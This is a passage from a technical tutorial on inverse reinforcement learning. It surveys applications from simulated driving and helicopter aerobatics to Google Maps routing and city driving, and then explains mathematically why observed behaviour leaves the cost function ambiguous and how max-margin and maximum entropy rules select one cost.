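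The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and then preferred the right lane. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two more styles were versions of these that centred on the right lane, and the last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. The table below shows three of the styles, with features as shares of driving time and costs equal to the published reward weights with their signs flipped.

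| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Expert | 0% | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% | 7% |
| | Learner | 0.01% | 0.04% | 9% | 23% | 60% | 8% |
| | Cost weight | 0.077 | 0.044 | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.032 | 0.004 |
| Nasty | Expert | 12% | 0% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| | Learner | 13% | 0% | 10% | 32% | 58% | 0% |
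| | Cost weight | −0.234 | 0.110 | −0.009 | −0.049 | −0.058 | 0.006 |
| Middle lane | Expert | 6% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Learner | 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Cost weight | −0.009 | 0.011 | 0.277 | −0.813 | 0.510 | 0.015 |

The learner's behaviour resembles the expert's in every style, though in the nasty style the learner spent 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the expert did. We should expect some mismatch from a single policy, since the guarantee of a close match applies to the mixture of policies. Abbeel and Ng claim only a qualitative match in style, because they had no true cost with which to score the learner.

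They also remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee this. The weights penalise collisions for the nice driver and reward them for the nasty driver. The middle-lane driver's weights are odder. That driver never used the other two lanes or left the road, so the demonstration gives no reason to rank these four alternatives. Yet the right lane has a cost of 0.510, the left lane 0.277, and driving off either side of the road less than 0.02. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a planner with these weights would probably drive off the road rather than change lanes.

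### Helicopters

On real machines nobody knows the true cost, so researchers have to judge the result by the machine's behaviour. The tests also differ in how much of the cost the machine learned and how much its designers wrote.

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) applied the 2004 algorithm to a radio-controlled helicopter weighing about 6 kg. They learned a model of its dynamics from flight data and gave the cost 24 features, including squared errors in position, speed and orientation and the squared change in the controls from one moment to the next. The algorithm proposed weights based on a pilot's demonstrations, but many of them produced policies that were unsafe to fly. A bad policy in an early round does no harm in the driving simulator, but here it could destroy the helicopter. Mixing policies would not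 help, because the helicopter would still fly the unsafe ones some of the time.

The team kept the idea but did the IRL step by hand. They looked for the features that differed most between the helicopter's flight and the pilot's, and raised or lowered the weights on those features. For example, the helicopter's first real flips had oscillations that the pilot's did not, so they increased the penalty on abrupt control changes. This took only a few rounds. The helicopter completed four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had managed before. One was a "funnel", a fast sideways circle with the tail pointing at the centre. It flew 12 circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can hold that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

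For their later, more spectacular flights, the group learned the path to fly instead of the weights. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow and kept the best five or so. No pilot flies a manoeuvre perfectly, but the errors differ between attempts. Their method treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one intended path, flown slightly too fast or too slow in places. It aligns the copies in time and estimates the intended path, subject to the helicopter's dynamics. It also uses the aligned recordings to correct the dynamics model locally.

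The designers wrote the cost themselves, as a penalty for straying from the estimated path, and found that many versions worked. They also added the kind of advice an instructor gives, such as keeping a flip in one place. Tracking a fixed path suits an airshow, which has no traffic and repeats the same routine.

With this method, the helicopter flew the "tic-toc", swinging like an upside-down pendulum, on the first attempt. The team had failed repeatedly with paths drawn by hand. The typical position error was 3.29 metres on the first full airshow and fell to 1.75 metres after the team added the helicopter's own flight data to the model. The helicopter also made 25 landings with the engine off, all of them gentle. The expert pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. These flights are strong evidence for learning from demonstrations but provide little evidence about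 inferring a cost, since the only cost used was written by hand.

### A walking robot

Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, did learn the weights. Their robot, LittleDog, a small four-legged machine built by Boston Dynamics, had to cross rocky terrain. Even an expert would struggle to demonstrate a whole crossing, because that means choosing every foothold well. They therefore used one planner for the body's path and another for the footsteps, and collected advice on each separately.

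The two planners share one set of weights. A foothold's cost is a weighted sum of features such as the slope and roughness of the ground and the size of the triangle formed by the other three feet. The cost of a body position is based on the average of these features over the footholds near where the feet would normally go. An expert drew one path across an easy terrain, then pointed out a better foothold in 20 places where the robot had stepped badly. Each correction adds the constraint that the better foothold should cost less than any other within reach. The learner searches for small weights that satisfy as many of these constraints as possible, while also giving the expert's path a lower cost than the alternatives. Collecting all the advice took about ten minutes.

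| Advice used | Easy terrain | Harder terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.25 s | fell |

The harder terrain is the more interesting test because the expert gave no advice on it, so the robot had to apply the learned weights to new ground. With footstep advice alone, the robot still got across but took a very roundabout route. On the easy terrain, it did worse with path advice alone than with no advice. Before this project, the same researchers had spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of their attempts was significantly better than the one learned from ten minutes of advice. The researchers still designed the features, both planners and the rules for which footholds were physically possible.

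### Taxi routes and Google Maps

Route choice suits IRL unusually well. The map supplies the transitions, and planning means finding the lowest-cost path. A single cost function works for every destination, whereas a learned policy would need a different rule for each.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tracked 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. They described the more than 300,000 segments of their road network with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The model learned a weight for each feature, assuming that the probability of a driver taking a route falls exponentially as its cost rises. The researchers then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips held out of the training data, given only the start and destination.

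The predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's on 53.0% of the trips. Predicting the fastest route achieved 43.1%, and an earlier max-margin method achieved 46.6%. Ziebart and colleagues also published the learned costs, converted into seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour on interstates. Each extra road segment, for example, added the equivalent of 1.4 seconds to a route's cost. But they describe recovering a driver's exact weights as an ill-posed problem, and their evidence for the model is how well it predicts routes.

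Google applied IRL to a much larger network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road graph with 200 million states, 110 million training trips and a cost with 360 million parameters. Training took 1.4 GPU-years. Engineers had already written a cost that combined predicted travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Google started from that cost and learned adjustments to it, mostly through a separate parameter for every link in the graph.

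The measure of success was how often the lowest-cost route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, in the regions with data, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%.

In tests of driving in nine metropolitan areas, the handwritten cost matched 42.7% of trips. Google's new algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple weighted sum of features and 50.3% with the full set of parameters. An older maximum entropy method matched 50.1% with the same full set, so most of the gain seems to come from the richer class of cost functions. The paper reports the new algorithm's small lead over the next-best method as statistically significant, but at a threshold of $p<0.122$, looser than the usual 0.05. The new algorithm had a clearer advantage in training,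 which was 70% faster.

One correction in Nottingham shows why these parameters are hard to read as preferences. The map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers kept using the road because the gate is almost never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for that segment. The bonus cancels an error in the map and is not evidence that drivers like gates. Preferences are also hard to infer because the demonstrations came from people using the app's navigation, and some of them were probably just following the route the app had suggested using the old cost.

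The cost is easy to deploy because Google computes it for every road segment in advance and stores the results, so a fast search can answer each request (*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, 2023). Barnes also mentions improvements in live tests with users but gives no figures.

### City driving

The car company Motional has tested IRL on public roads in Las Vegas. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes its planner, DriveIRL, which learns only part of the driving task. Handwritten code generates 50 to 150 trajectories for the next few seconds and filters out the unsafe ones. A small neural network, trained on about 556 hours of expert driving, scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The researchers removed lane changes from the data because they mainly wanted the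 car to learn to follow traffic well.

DriveIRL's network uses input features chosen by hand. In simulation, removing the feature for time to collision raised the planner's collision score from 0.001 to 0.055. On the road, DriveIRL drove a car through heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, where the car ahead braked suddenly and other cars cut in. But according to a later Motional paper, the safety driver had to take over several times.

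That paper, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), keeps the learned scorer, now trained on 1,360 hours of driving, and replaces the code that proposes trajectories. A tree search simulates sequences of small changes in acceleration and passes the most promising ones to the scorer, which picks the most human-like. The system controls only the car's speed along a lane chosen in advance. Tomov and colleagues tested it on more than 7,000 simulated scenarios and over 500 miles of real driving. They report that, among the planners they compared, it had the best overall balance of four measures of behaviour: safety, progress, comfort and similarity to human driving.

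Motional's engineers wrote the search's own cost by hand, with weights of 10 for collisions and for following too closely, 0.2 for acceleration and 0.05 for jerk. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify weights like these, but Motional's engineers specified them for safety and progress, and used the learned score for the finer question of what feels natural. For each recorded scene, the network learns to pick the candidate closest to what the human driver did, so training does not require solving an MDP repeatedly. Because the network learns to rank the trajectories that the search tends to propose, its scores for very different trajectories may be unreliable.

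## Why behaviour does not determine the cost

Two minutes of driving in the middle lane could not show whether Abbeel and Ng's driver would rather change lanes or leave the road, and neither could more recordings of the same driving.

Under a definition usually attributed to Jacques Hadamard, a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, has only one, and the solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. IRL meets the first requirement trivially, because a cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and is therefore a solution for any behaviour. It fails the second because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Whether it meets the third depends on which costs the learner considers and on what counts as a slight change.

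We can see how many solutions there are by considering the most favourable case, where the expert is optimal and the learner knows the transition probabilities and exactly what the expert does in every state.

### The condition for a policy to be optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which state costs make a given policy optimal. Suppose the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state. This loses no generality for a deterministic expert, since we can number the actions differently in each state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, let $c$ be the vector of state costs, and let $V(s)$ be the expert's expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. The expert pays $c(s)$ now and the discounted cost of the next state later, so

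$$V=c+\gamma P_{a_1}V,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}c.$$

A policy is optimal in every state exactly when the agent can never save by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. A single use of action $a$ costs $c+\gamma P_aV$ in total, and the expert's own action costs $c+\gamma P_{a_1}V$. The current state's cost appears in both, so it cancels, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides. What remains is $P_aV\ge P_{a_1}V$, which means that no alternative leads to cheaper states on average. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, here in terms of costs:

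$$(P_a-P_{a_1})(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}c\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } a\neq a_1.$$

The inequality must hold in every entry, so there is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. On the 128 by 128 grid with four actions, there are 49,152 inequalities for 16,384 unknown costs. Having more inequalities than unknowns is not enough to determine the cost, because each inequality only rules out the costs on one side of a plane. If $c$ satisfies all the inequalities, so do any positive multiple of $c$ and the sum of $c$ and any other solution. The solutions therefore form a convex cone with the zero cost at its tip.

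Any cost that is the same in every state also satisfies the condition, because the agent incurs the same cost wherever it goes. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note that one could pass these constraints to a linear-programming solver without an objective. But the solver could then return a cost of zero in every state, whichever policy the expert followed.

### Two states

Consider an agent with two states and a discount factor of 0.9. In either state it can stay or switch to the other. Each step in state 1 has a cost of 0, and each step in state 2 has a cost of −1. The best policy is to switch out of state 1 and stay in state 2. Its total discounted cost is $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$ starting from state 2 and $0+0.9\times(-10)=-9$ starting from state 1.

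Now suppose we can see the policy but not the costs. If the states cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per step, the expert's totals are $V(2)=10c_2$ and $V(1)=c_1+9c_2$. The expert's action always leads to state 2 and the alternative always leads to state 1, so the expert's policy is optimal if $V(1)\ge V(2)$, which simplifies to $c_1\ge c_2$.

Every pair of costs that gives state 2 the lower cost, or equivalently every pair of rewards with $R_2 > R_1$, gives the same optimal policy. The true costs $(0,-1)$ meet this condition, and so do $(1,0)$ and $(5,4.99)$. If the two costs are equal, every policy is optimal.

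These costs differ in how much better state 2 is than state 1. Suppose switching states now carries an extra cost of 1. Under the true costs, moving from state 1 to state 2 saves 9, so the agent should move. Under $(5,4.99)$, the move saves only 0.09, so the agent should stay. Observing the expert without the extra cost cannot show which the expert would do.

### The feasible cost set

Ng and Russell's condition applies to state costs. For costs that also depend on the action, and for experts who choose at random, the feasible cost set follows from writing the MDP as a linear program, as Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, do. The program looks for the cheapest occupancy measure:

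$$\min_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)c(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\rho(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\rho(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The constraints require the discounted visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted transitions into it. Every $\rho$ that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy.

A linear program has a dual, which is a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual variables are numbers $V(s)$, one per state:

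$$\max_V\ \sum_s p_0(s)V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\le c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\ \text{ for every } s,a.$$

Any $V$ that satisfies these constraints is a lower bound on the cost from each state, and solving the dual gives the highest such bound. The slack $A(s,a)$ is the right-hand side of the constraint minus the left. At the optimum, this slack is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once and behaving optimally afterwards.

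The complementary slackness theorem says that the expert's occupancy measure $\rho_E$ is optimal exactly when some $V$ satisfies the dual constraints and has $\rho_E(s,a)A(s,a)=0$ for every pair. In other words, the slack must be zero wherever the expert goes. Rearranging the definition of slack then describes every feasible cost:

$$c(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+A(s,a),$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state, and $A$ can take any non-negative values as long as it is zero for the state-action pairs the expert uses. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward version of this formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

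It is easy to check that all these costs work. When we add up the discounted costs along a trajectory, each $V$ term cancels with one from the next step, leaving only the first. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_s p_0(s)V(s)+\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)A(s,a).$$

The first sum is the same for every policy. The second is zero for the expert's policy and cannot be negative for any other policy, so no policy has a lower cost than the expert's.

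The formula also shows how weakly the policy constrains the cost. The grid has 65,536 state-action costs. If the expert is deterministic, we can choose any 16,384 values of $V$ and any 49,152 non-negative values of $A$, which gives as many adjustable numbers as there are costs. Knowing the whole policy rules out many costs, but it does not reduce the dimension of the set of costs that remain.

### Corners and edges

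The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners each correspond to a deterministic policy. A cost defines the direction in this space in which total cost falls fastest, and the optimal policy is the point furthest in that direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasible set as the normal cone at the expert's point, which is the set of directions in which no other point lies further.

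The three roads from the earlier example show this in two dimensions, where A at $(1,0)$, B at $(0,1)$ and C at $(0,0)$ form a triangle. An expert who always takes A is optimal if $w_1\le 0$ and $w_1\le w_2$, which covers 135 of the 360 degrees of possible weight directions. Always taking B is also optimal for 135 degrees, and always taking C for the other 90, because a sharper corner is optimal for a wider range of directions.

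An expert who divides trips between A and B is on an edge of the triangle, so the weights must satisfy $w_1=w_2\le 0$, which leaves a single direction. An expert who uses all three roads is inside the triangle, and only zero weights make that behaviour optimal. Varied behaviour narrows the set of possible weights only because an exactly optimal expert who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. Experts who always do the same thing in the same state leave the widest choice of costs.

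### Where the ambiguity comes from

Constants, positive scaling, potential shaping, slack, unvisited states and finite data each keep the cost from being unique. The first four do so even when we know the whole policy. The table applies them to the two-state example. Every row except the last has the same optimal policy. The final column gives the extra cost of making one wrong move and then returning to that policy. This extra cost is the same from either state.

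| Change to the cost | Stay in 1 | Switch to 2 | Stay in 2 | Switch to 1 | Extra cost of one wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Add 1 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Multiply by 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 9 |
| Shape with potential 10 on state 2 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Add 5 to both wrong moves | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Multiply by 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

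Adding 1 to every cost raises every policy's total by 10, and multiplying every cost by 10 multiplies every total by 10. Neither changes which policy has the lowest total. Adding 1 has no effect on this choice only because the task never ends. If the agent could end an episode early, the extra cost of 1 per step would give it a reason to do so.

Fixing the scale is simple but does not remove every useless solution. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward. But a reward that is equal everywhere still meets both requirements and makes every policy optimal.

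Potential shaping changes the cost using any function $\Phi$ of the state:

$$c'(s,a)=c(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s').$$

A potential $\Phi$ changes the cost of each step by adding $\Phi$ of the current state and subtracting the discounted $\Phi$ of the next state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, all of these terms cancel except the first, so every policy's expected total changes by the same amount, the average of $\Phi$ over the starting states. Adding a constant to the cost is a special case. With $\gamma=0.9$, a potential of 10 in every state adds 1 to the cost of every step.

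With a potential of 10 on state 2 alone, the two-state agent receives a reward of 9 for arriving in state 2, 0 for staying there and −9 for leaving. Someone who read these numbers as preferences might conclude that the agent values moving to state 2 but does not care about being there. Under the original cost, the move itself earns nothing and only being in state 2 is rewarded. Both costs give the same policy, and they would even if the expert started equally often in each state.

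Ng and his colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that any change other than shaping and positive scaling can alter the optimal policy, unless we assume more about the MDP. In IRL, we usually assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. We can then also raise the cost of suboptimal actions by any amount without changing the optimal policy.

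This is the slack $A$ in the formula for the feasible set. The rest of the formula is the zero cost shaped with $V$ as the potential, as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes for rewards. An optimal expert's behaviour shows that the extra cost of a wrong move is not negative, but not whether it is 0.9 or 5.9. If the expert never crashes the car and never takes a slightly slower lane, its behaviour may not show which is worse.

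Ties between actions add to the ambiguity. An expert who always takes one of two equally good roads behaves just like an expert who strongly prefers that road. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses an expert who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. The policy then determines exactly which actions are optimal in each state, and every reward that makes only those actions optimal remains possible. The assumption also rules out the zero cost for a deterministic expert with more than one action, because under a zero cost the expert would sometimes take the others. In the two-state example, the assumption changes $c_1\ge c_2$ to $c_1>c_2$.

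Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the cost will be used. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of the ambiguity if every remaining reward would lead to the same result. Under their assumption about ties, planning in the same MDP is tolerant because every remaining reward has the same optimal policies. Explaining the expert's motives and planning in an MDP with different transition probabilities are not tolerant.

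Costs that depend on the next state add another kind of ambiguity. If an action succeeds half the time, a cost of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a cost of 1 for either outcome, so an agent that minimises expected cost will behave identically under both. Costs of the form $c(s,a)$ avoid this ambiguity because they specify only the average over next states.

### States the expert never visits

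So far we have assumed that the learner knows what the expert would do in every state, but recordings only cover the states the expert reached. Suppose the two-state expert always starts in state 2 and stays there. This behaviour is optimal under the original cost, but also under a cost where staying in state 2 is free, leaving it costs 10, staying in state 1 costs −1 per step, and switching from state 1 to state 2 is free. The agent would be better off in state 1, but moving there and staying would cost $10+0.9\times(-10)=1$, compared with 0 for remaining in state 2. If we placed the agent in state 1, it would stay there under this cost and leave under the original one.

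Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, costs in unvisited states can be almost anything, provided that the actions leading there cost enough to offset any advantage of reaching them. Definitions of the feasible set differ in how they treat these states. Metelli and colleagues require the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, require only that the policy's total cost from the starting distribution be as low as possible, so their set is larger. Junca and Leiva avoid the difference by assuming that the agent can start in any state.

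The stricter definition is less useful when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) bounds the feasible set with a smaller set inside it and a larger set around it. If the recorded behaviour misses at least one state at every step of the task, then under the stricter definition every reward in the smaller set has a trivial form. The paper therefore concludes that the smaller set is not an interesting target for learning.

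### Finite data and the question of stability

With finite data, the learner has to estimate the expert's policy, and often the transition probabilities too, so it matters whether small errors in these estimates lead to only small errors in the feasible set. This stability is Hadamard's third requirement, applied to the set instead of to a single cost.

Metelli and colleagues bound the distance between two feasible sets when rewards can depend freely on the state, the action and the time step. They define this distance as the furthest that a reward in either set can be from the nearest reward in the other. It is at most twice a measure of how different the two problems are, so small changes in the transition probabilities change the feasible set only slightly. For the expert's policy, though, the measure depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not on how often, so going from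 never taking an action to taking it once in a million times counts as a large change.

If we assume the expert is exactly optimal, one rare action can shrink the set of feasible costs. Suppose the expert in the two-state example leaves state 2 once in a million steps. An optimal expert would do this only if leaving were as good as staying. If the cost depends only on the state, this means $c_1=c_2$, so the feasible set shrinks from half of the plane to a line. One recording error could have the same effect. Many methods allow for some noise in the expert's choices instead of assuming exact optimality.

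Restricting which rewards are allowed makes the set of inferred rewards less stable. In one example from Metelli and colleagues, the reward can depend only on the state. An expert chooses an action that leads to state X slightly more than half the time and to state Y otherwise, over an alternative that leads to each equally often. We should infer that the expert likes X at least as much as Y. But if we estimate the chosen action's probability of reaching X as slightly below one half, we will infer the opposite. An arbitrarily small error in the probability can therefore put the estimated set of rewards far from the true one.

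If the reward could also depend on the action, a tiny penalty on the alternative would compensate for the error. The same instability arises when the reward must be the same at every time step, or when every wrong action must be worse by a fixed margin. IRL researchers often adopt these restrictions to reduce the ambiguity.

Learning the feasible set can also take a lot of data. Metelli and colleagues let the learner query the environment and the expert in any state, which is far more convenient than recording whole trajectories. Even so, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows with the square of the number of states and the cube of the number of steps. Querying everything the same number of times comes close to this lower bound, so no strategy can do much better in the worst case.

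A learner may still need to query the expert in every state even when the features are known and it has only a few weights to find. Lazzati and colleagues show this using a task with one step and two actions. The only feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, the feature's weight can be any bonus. If the expert takes the second action in just one state and the first in all the others, the weight must be zero, because the same weight applies everywhere. A learner that has not checked every state cannot tell these cases apart, so with a million states it needs at least a million queries.

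The example depends on treating every reward as either feasible or infeasible. If the million states are equally likely, an expert who takes the second action in one of them gives up only a millionth of the bonus on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose grading each reward by how much the expert loses under it compared with an optimal policy. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake. If the reward for the cake is 1, the person loses 0.01 when the reward for the muffin is 0.99, and 1 when it is 0. Neither reward function is feasible, but the first is clearly a better description. With suitable features, the number of samples needed to estimate this loss does not depend on the number of states. Grading rewards this way still does not make the cost unique, because every expert has zero loss under the zero reward.

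More demonstrations reduce estimation error but do not remove the ambiguity in the cost. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies an expert whose choices include a known kind of randomness, and proves that the squared error in the reward weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. But it measures the error only along directions that affect the expert's behaviour, so the distance between two sets of weights that predict the same behaviour counts as zero. We cannot tell which of the two is correct from any number of demonstrations.

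## Rules for choosing one cost among many

Anyone who needs a single cost has to pick it from the feasible set using a rule that the demonstrations don't supply. Abbeel and Ng could avoid the choice because they only needed a policy. Researchers who wanted the cost itself have proposed several rules, each of which adds an assumption about what costs are usually like or how experts make mistakes. If the assumption is wrong, the rule still returns a cost, which may fit the demonstrations perfectly.

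### The widest gap and the smallest costs

Ng and Russell's rule from 2000 has two parts. The expert's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the costs should be small. If the expert always takes action $a_1$, the rule solves

$$\max_c\ \sum_s\min_{a\neq a_1}\big[(P_a-P_{a_1})(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}c\big]_s-\lambda\sum_s|c(s)|,$$

where the expert's policy must be optimal under $c$ and no cost may exceed a fixed bound in size. The bracket measures how much more the agent should expect to pay from the next state onwards if it takes $a$ instead of $a_1$. Without the bound, the solver could widen every gap indefinitely by scaling up the costs. The penalty $\lambda$ favours simple costs, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that it tends to leave all but a few states at zero. The whole problem is a linear program, so standard software can solve it.

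In the two-state example, the bracket equals $c_1-c_2$ in both states, so the objective is

$$2(c_1-c_2)-\lambda(|c_1|+|c_2|).$$

Suppose costs must lie between −1 and 1. If $\lambda$ is below 2, widening the gap adds more to the objective than the penalty subtracts, so the program returns the extreme values $(1,-1)$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it returns zero for both states, which makes every policy optimal. The true costs, $(0,-1)$, are a solution only when $\lambda$ is exactly 2, where every other allowed pair with $c_1\ge 0\ge c_2$ is also a solution.

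The extreme costs lead to the same policy as the true ones, but their scale comes entirely from the bound. If switching states now added a cost of 10, an agent in state 1 should stay there under the true costs, since moving saves only 9, but it would move under $(1,-1)$, where moving saves 18.

The program also adds up the gaps over all states, so it can leave some at zero to get larger gaps elsewhere. A small error in the estimated transition probabilities could then make the expert's action worse than the alternative. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods gave no guarantee against this. Their rule finds the costs with the smallest sum of absolute values that make every gap at least 1.

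They prove that with enough data this rule returns a cost under which the expert is optimal. The amount of data grows roughly with the square of the number of states and with $1/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest gap that a cost whose absolute values add up to 1 can guarantee in every state. If the best such cost leaves the expert's action tied with another in any state, no finite amount is enough. The bound is very loose, requiring more than 13 million samples for the two-state example with a 5% chance of failure. The rule doesn't determine a single cost in that example either, because $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and every cost on the line between them have the same total size.

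These rules need the expert's whole policy. For cases with only recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell proposed a loop much like Abbeel and Ng's later algorithm. The difference, according to The Gradient, is that Ng and Russell's loop uses a linear program to choose the feature weights in each round.

### A margin that grows with the mistake

A route that differs from the expert's by one street is a much smaller mistake than one through the wrong town. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, therefore require the expert to win by more when the alternative is worse. A loss function $L_i(y)$ measures how far a path $y$ departs from the expert's path $y_i$ in example $i$, for instance by counting the map cells it visits that the expert did not. If $f_i(y)$ is the vector of feature totals along a path, the method solves

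$$\min_{w,\zeta}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+\frac{C}{n}\sum_i\zeta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot f_i(y_i)\le\min_y\big[w\cdot f_i(y)-L_i(y)\big]+\zeta_i.$$

A path with two wrong cells must have a cost at least 2 higher than the expert's, and one with fifty wrong cells at least 50 higher. The slack variables $\zeta_i$ allow violations, with a penalty set by $C$. Among weight vectors that meet these requirements equally well, the method returns the shortest. A designer can also pull the weights towards a prior guess instead of towards zero.

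To solve this, Ratliff and colleagues repeatedly run an ordinary path planner on a map where cells with a high loss have artificially low costs. This produces a path that has a low cost under the current weights but is very different from the expert's. The algorithm then raises the weights on features that this path has more of than the expert's, lowers the weights on features it has less of, and shrinks all the weights slightly.

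They tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. After training on a single example path over a satellite image, the planner followed roads in a part of the map it had not trained on. When trained on a different example, it stayed hidden among trees. On a second map, they compared the planner with a classifier that predicted the expert's next move directly. The classifier typically chose the right neighbouring cell 70% to 85% of the time, but the paths it produced were poor.

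The method can learn from many maps with different starts and goals. It aims only to make a planner reproduce the demonstrated paths, and it does not assume that the expert has a true cost. Ziebart and colleagues object that it has significant drawbacks when no single cost makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This happens often, either because people are inconsistent or because the features leave out something they care about.

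Suppose a commuter takes route A on 70 days out of 100 and route B on the other 30. Each day on A adds a constraint that B must cost more than A by a margin, and each day on B adds the reverse constraint. If choosing the wrong route counts as a loss of 1 and $C$ is large, the method makes B cost exactly 1 more than A, so the planner takes A every day. The result would be the same if the commuter took A on 51 days or on 99. Ratliff and colleagues also allow a squared penalty on violations, which they used in their experiments. With that penalty, the gap depends on how often the commuter takes each route, but the planner still takes A every day.

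### The least committed behaviour

Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues start from feature matching. Many distributions over paths match the expert's feature expectations, and choosing one of them could build in preferences that the evidence doesn't support. So they choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This is the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957.

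Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of path $\tau$, with feature totals $f_\tau$, in an environment without randomness. The problem is

$$\max_p\ -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau p(\tau)f_\tau=\hat\mu_E,\quad\sum_\tau p(\tau)=1.$$

To solve it, attach a multiplier to each constraint: a vector $w$ for the features and a number $\nu$ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives

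$$-\log p(\tau)-1-w\cdot f_\tau-\nu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\tau)=\frac{e^{-w\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(w)},\quad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{-w\cdot f_{\tau'}}.$$

The multipliers act as cost weights, although the problem was stated without a cost. Paths with equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by $e$, or about 2.7.

The remaining task is to find $w$. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $-w\cdot\hat\mu_E-\log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

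$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)f_\tau-\hat\mu_E,$$

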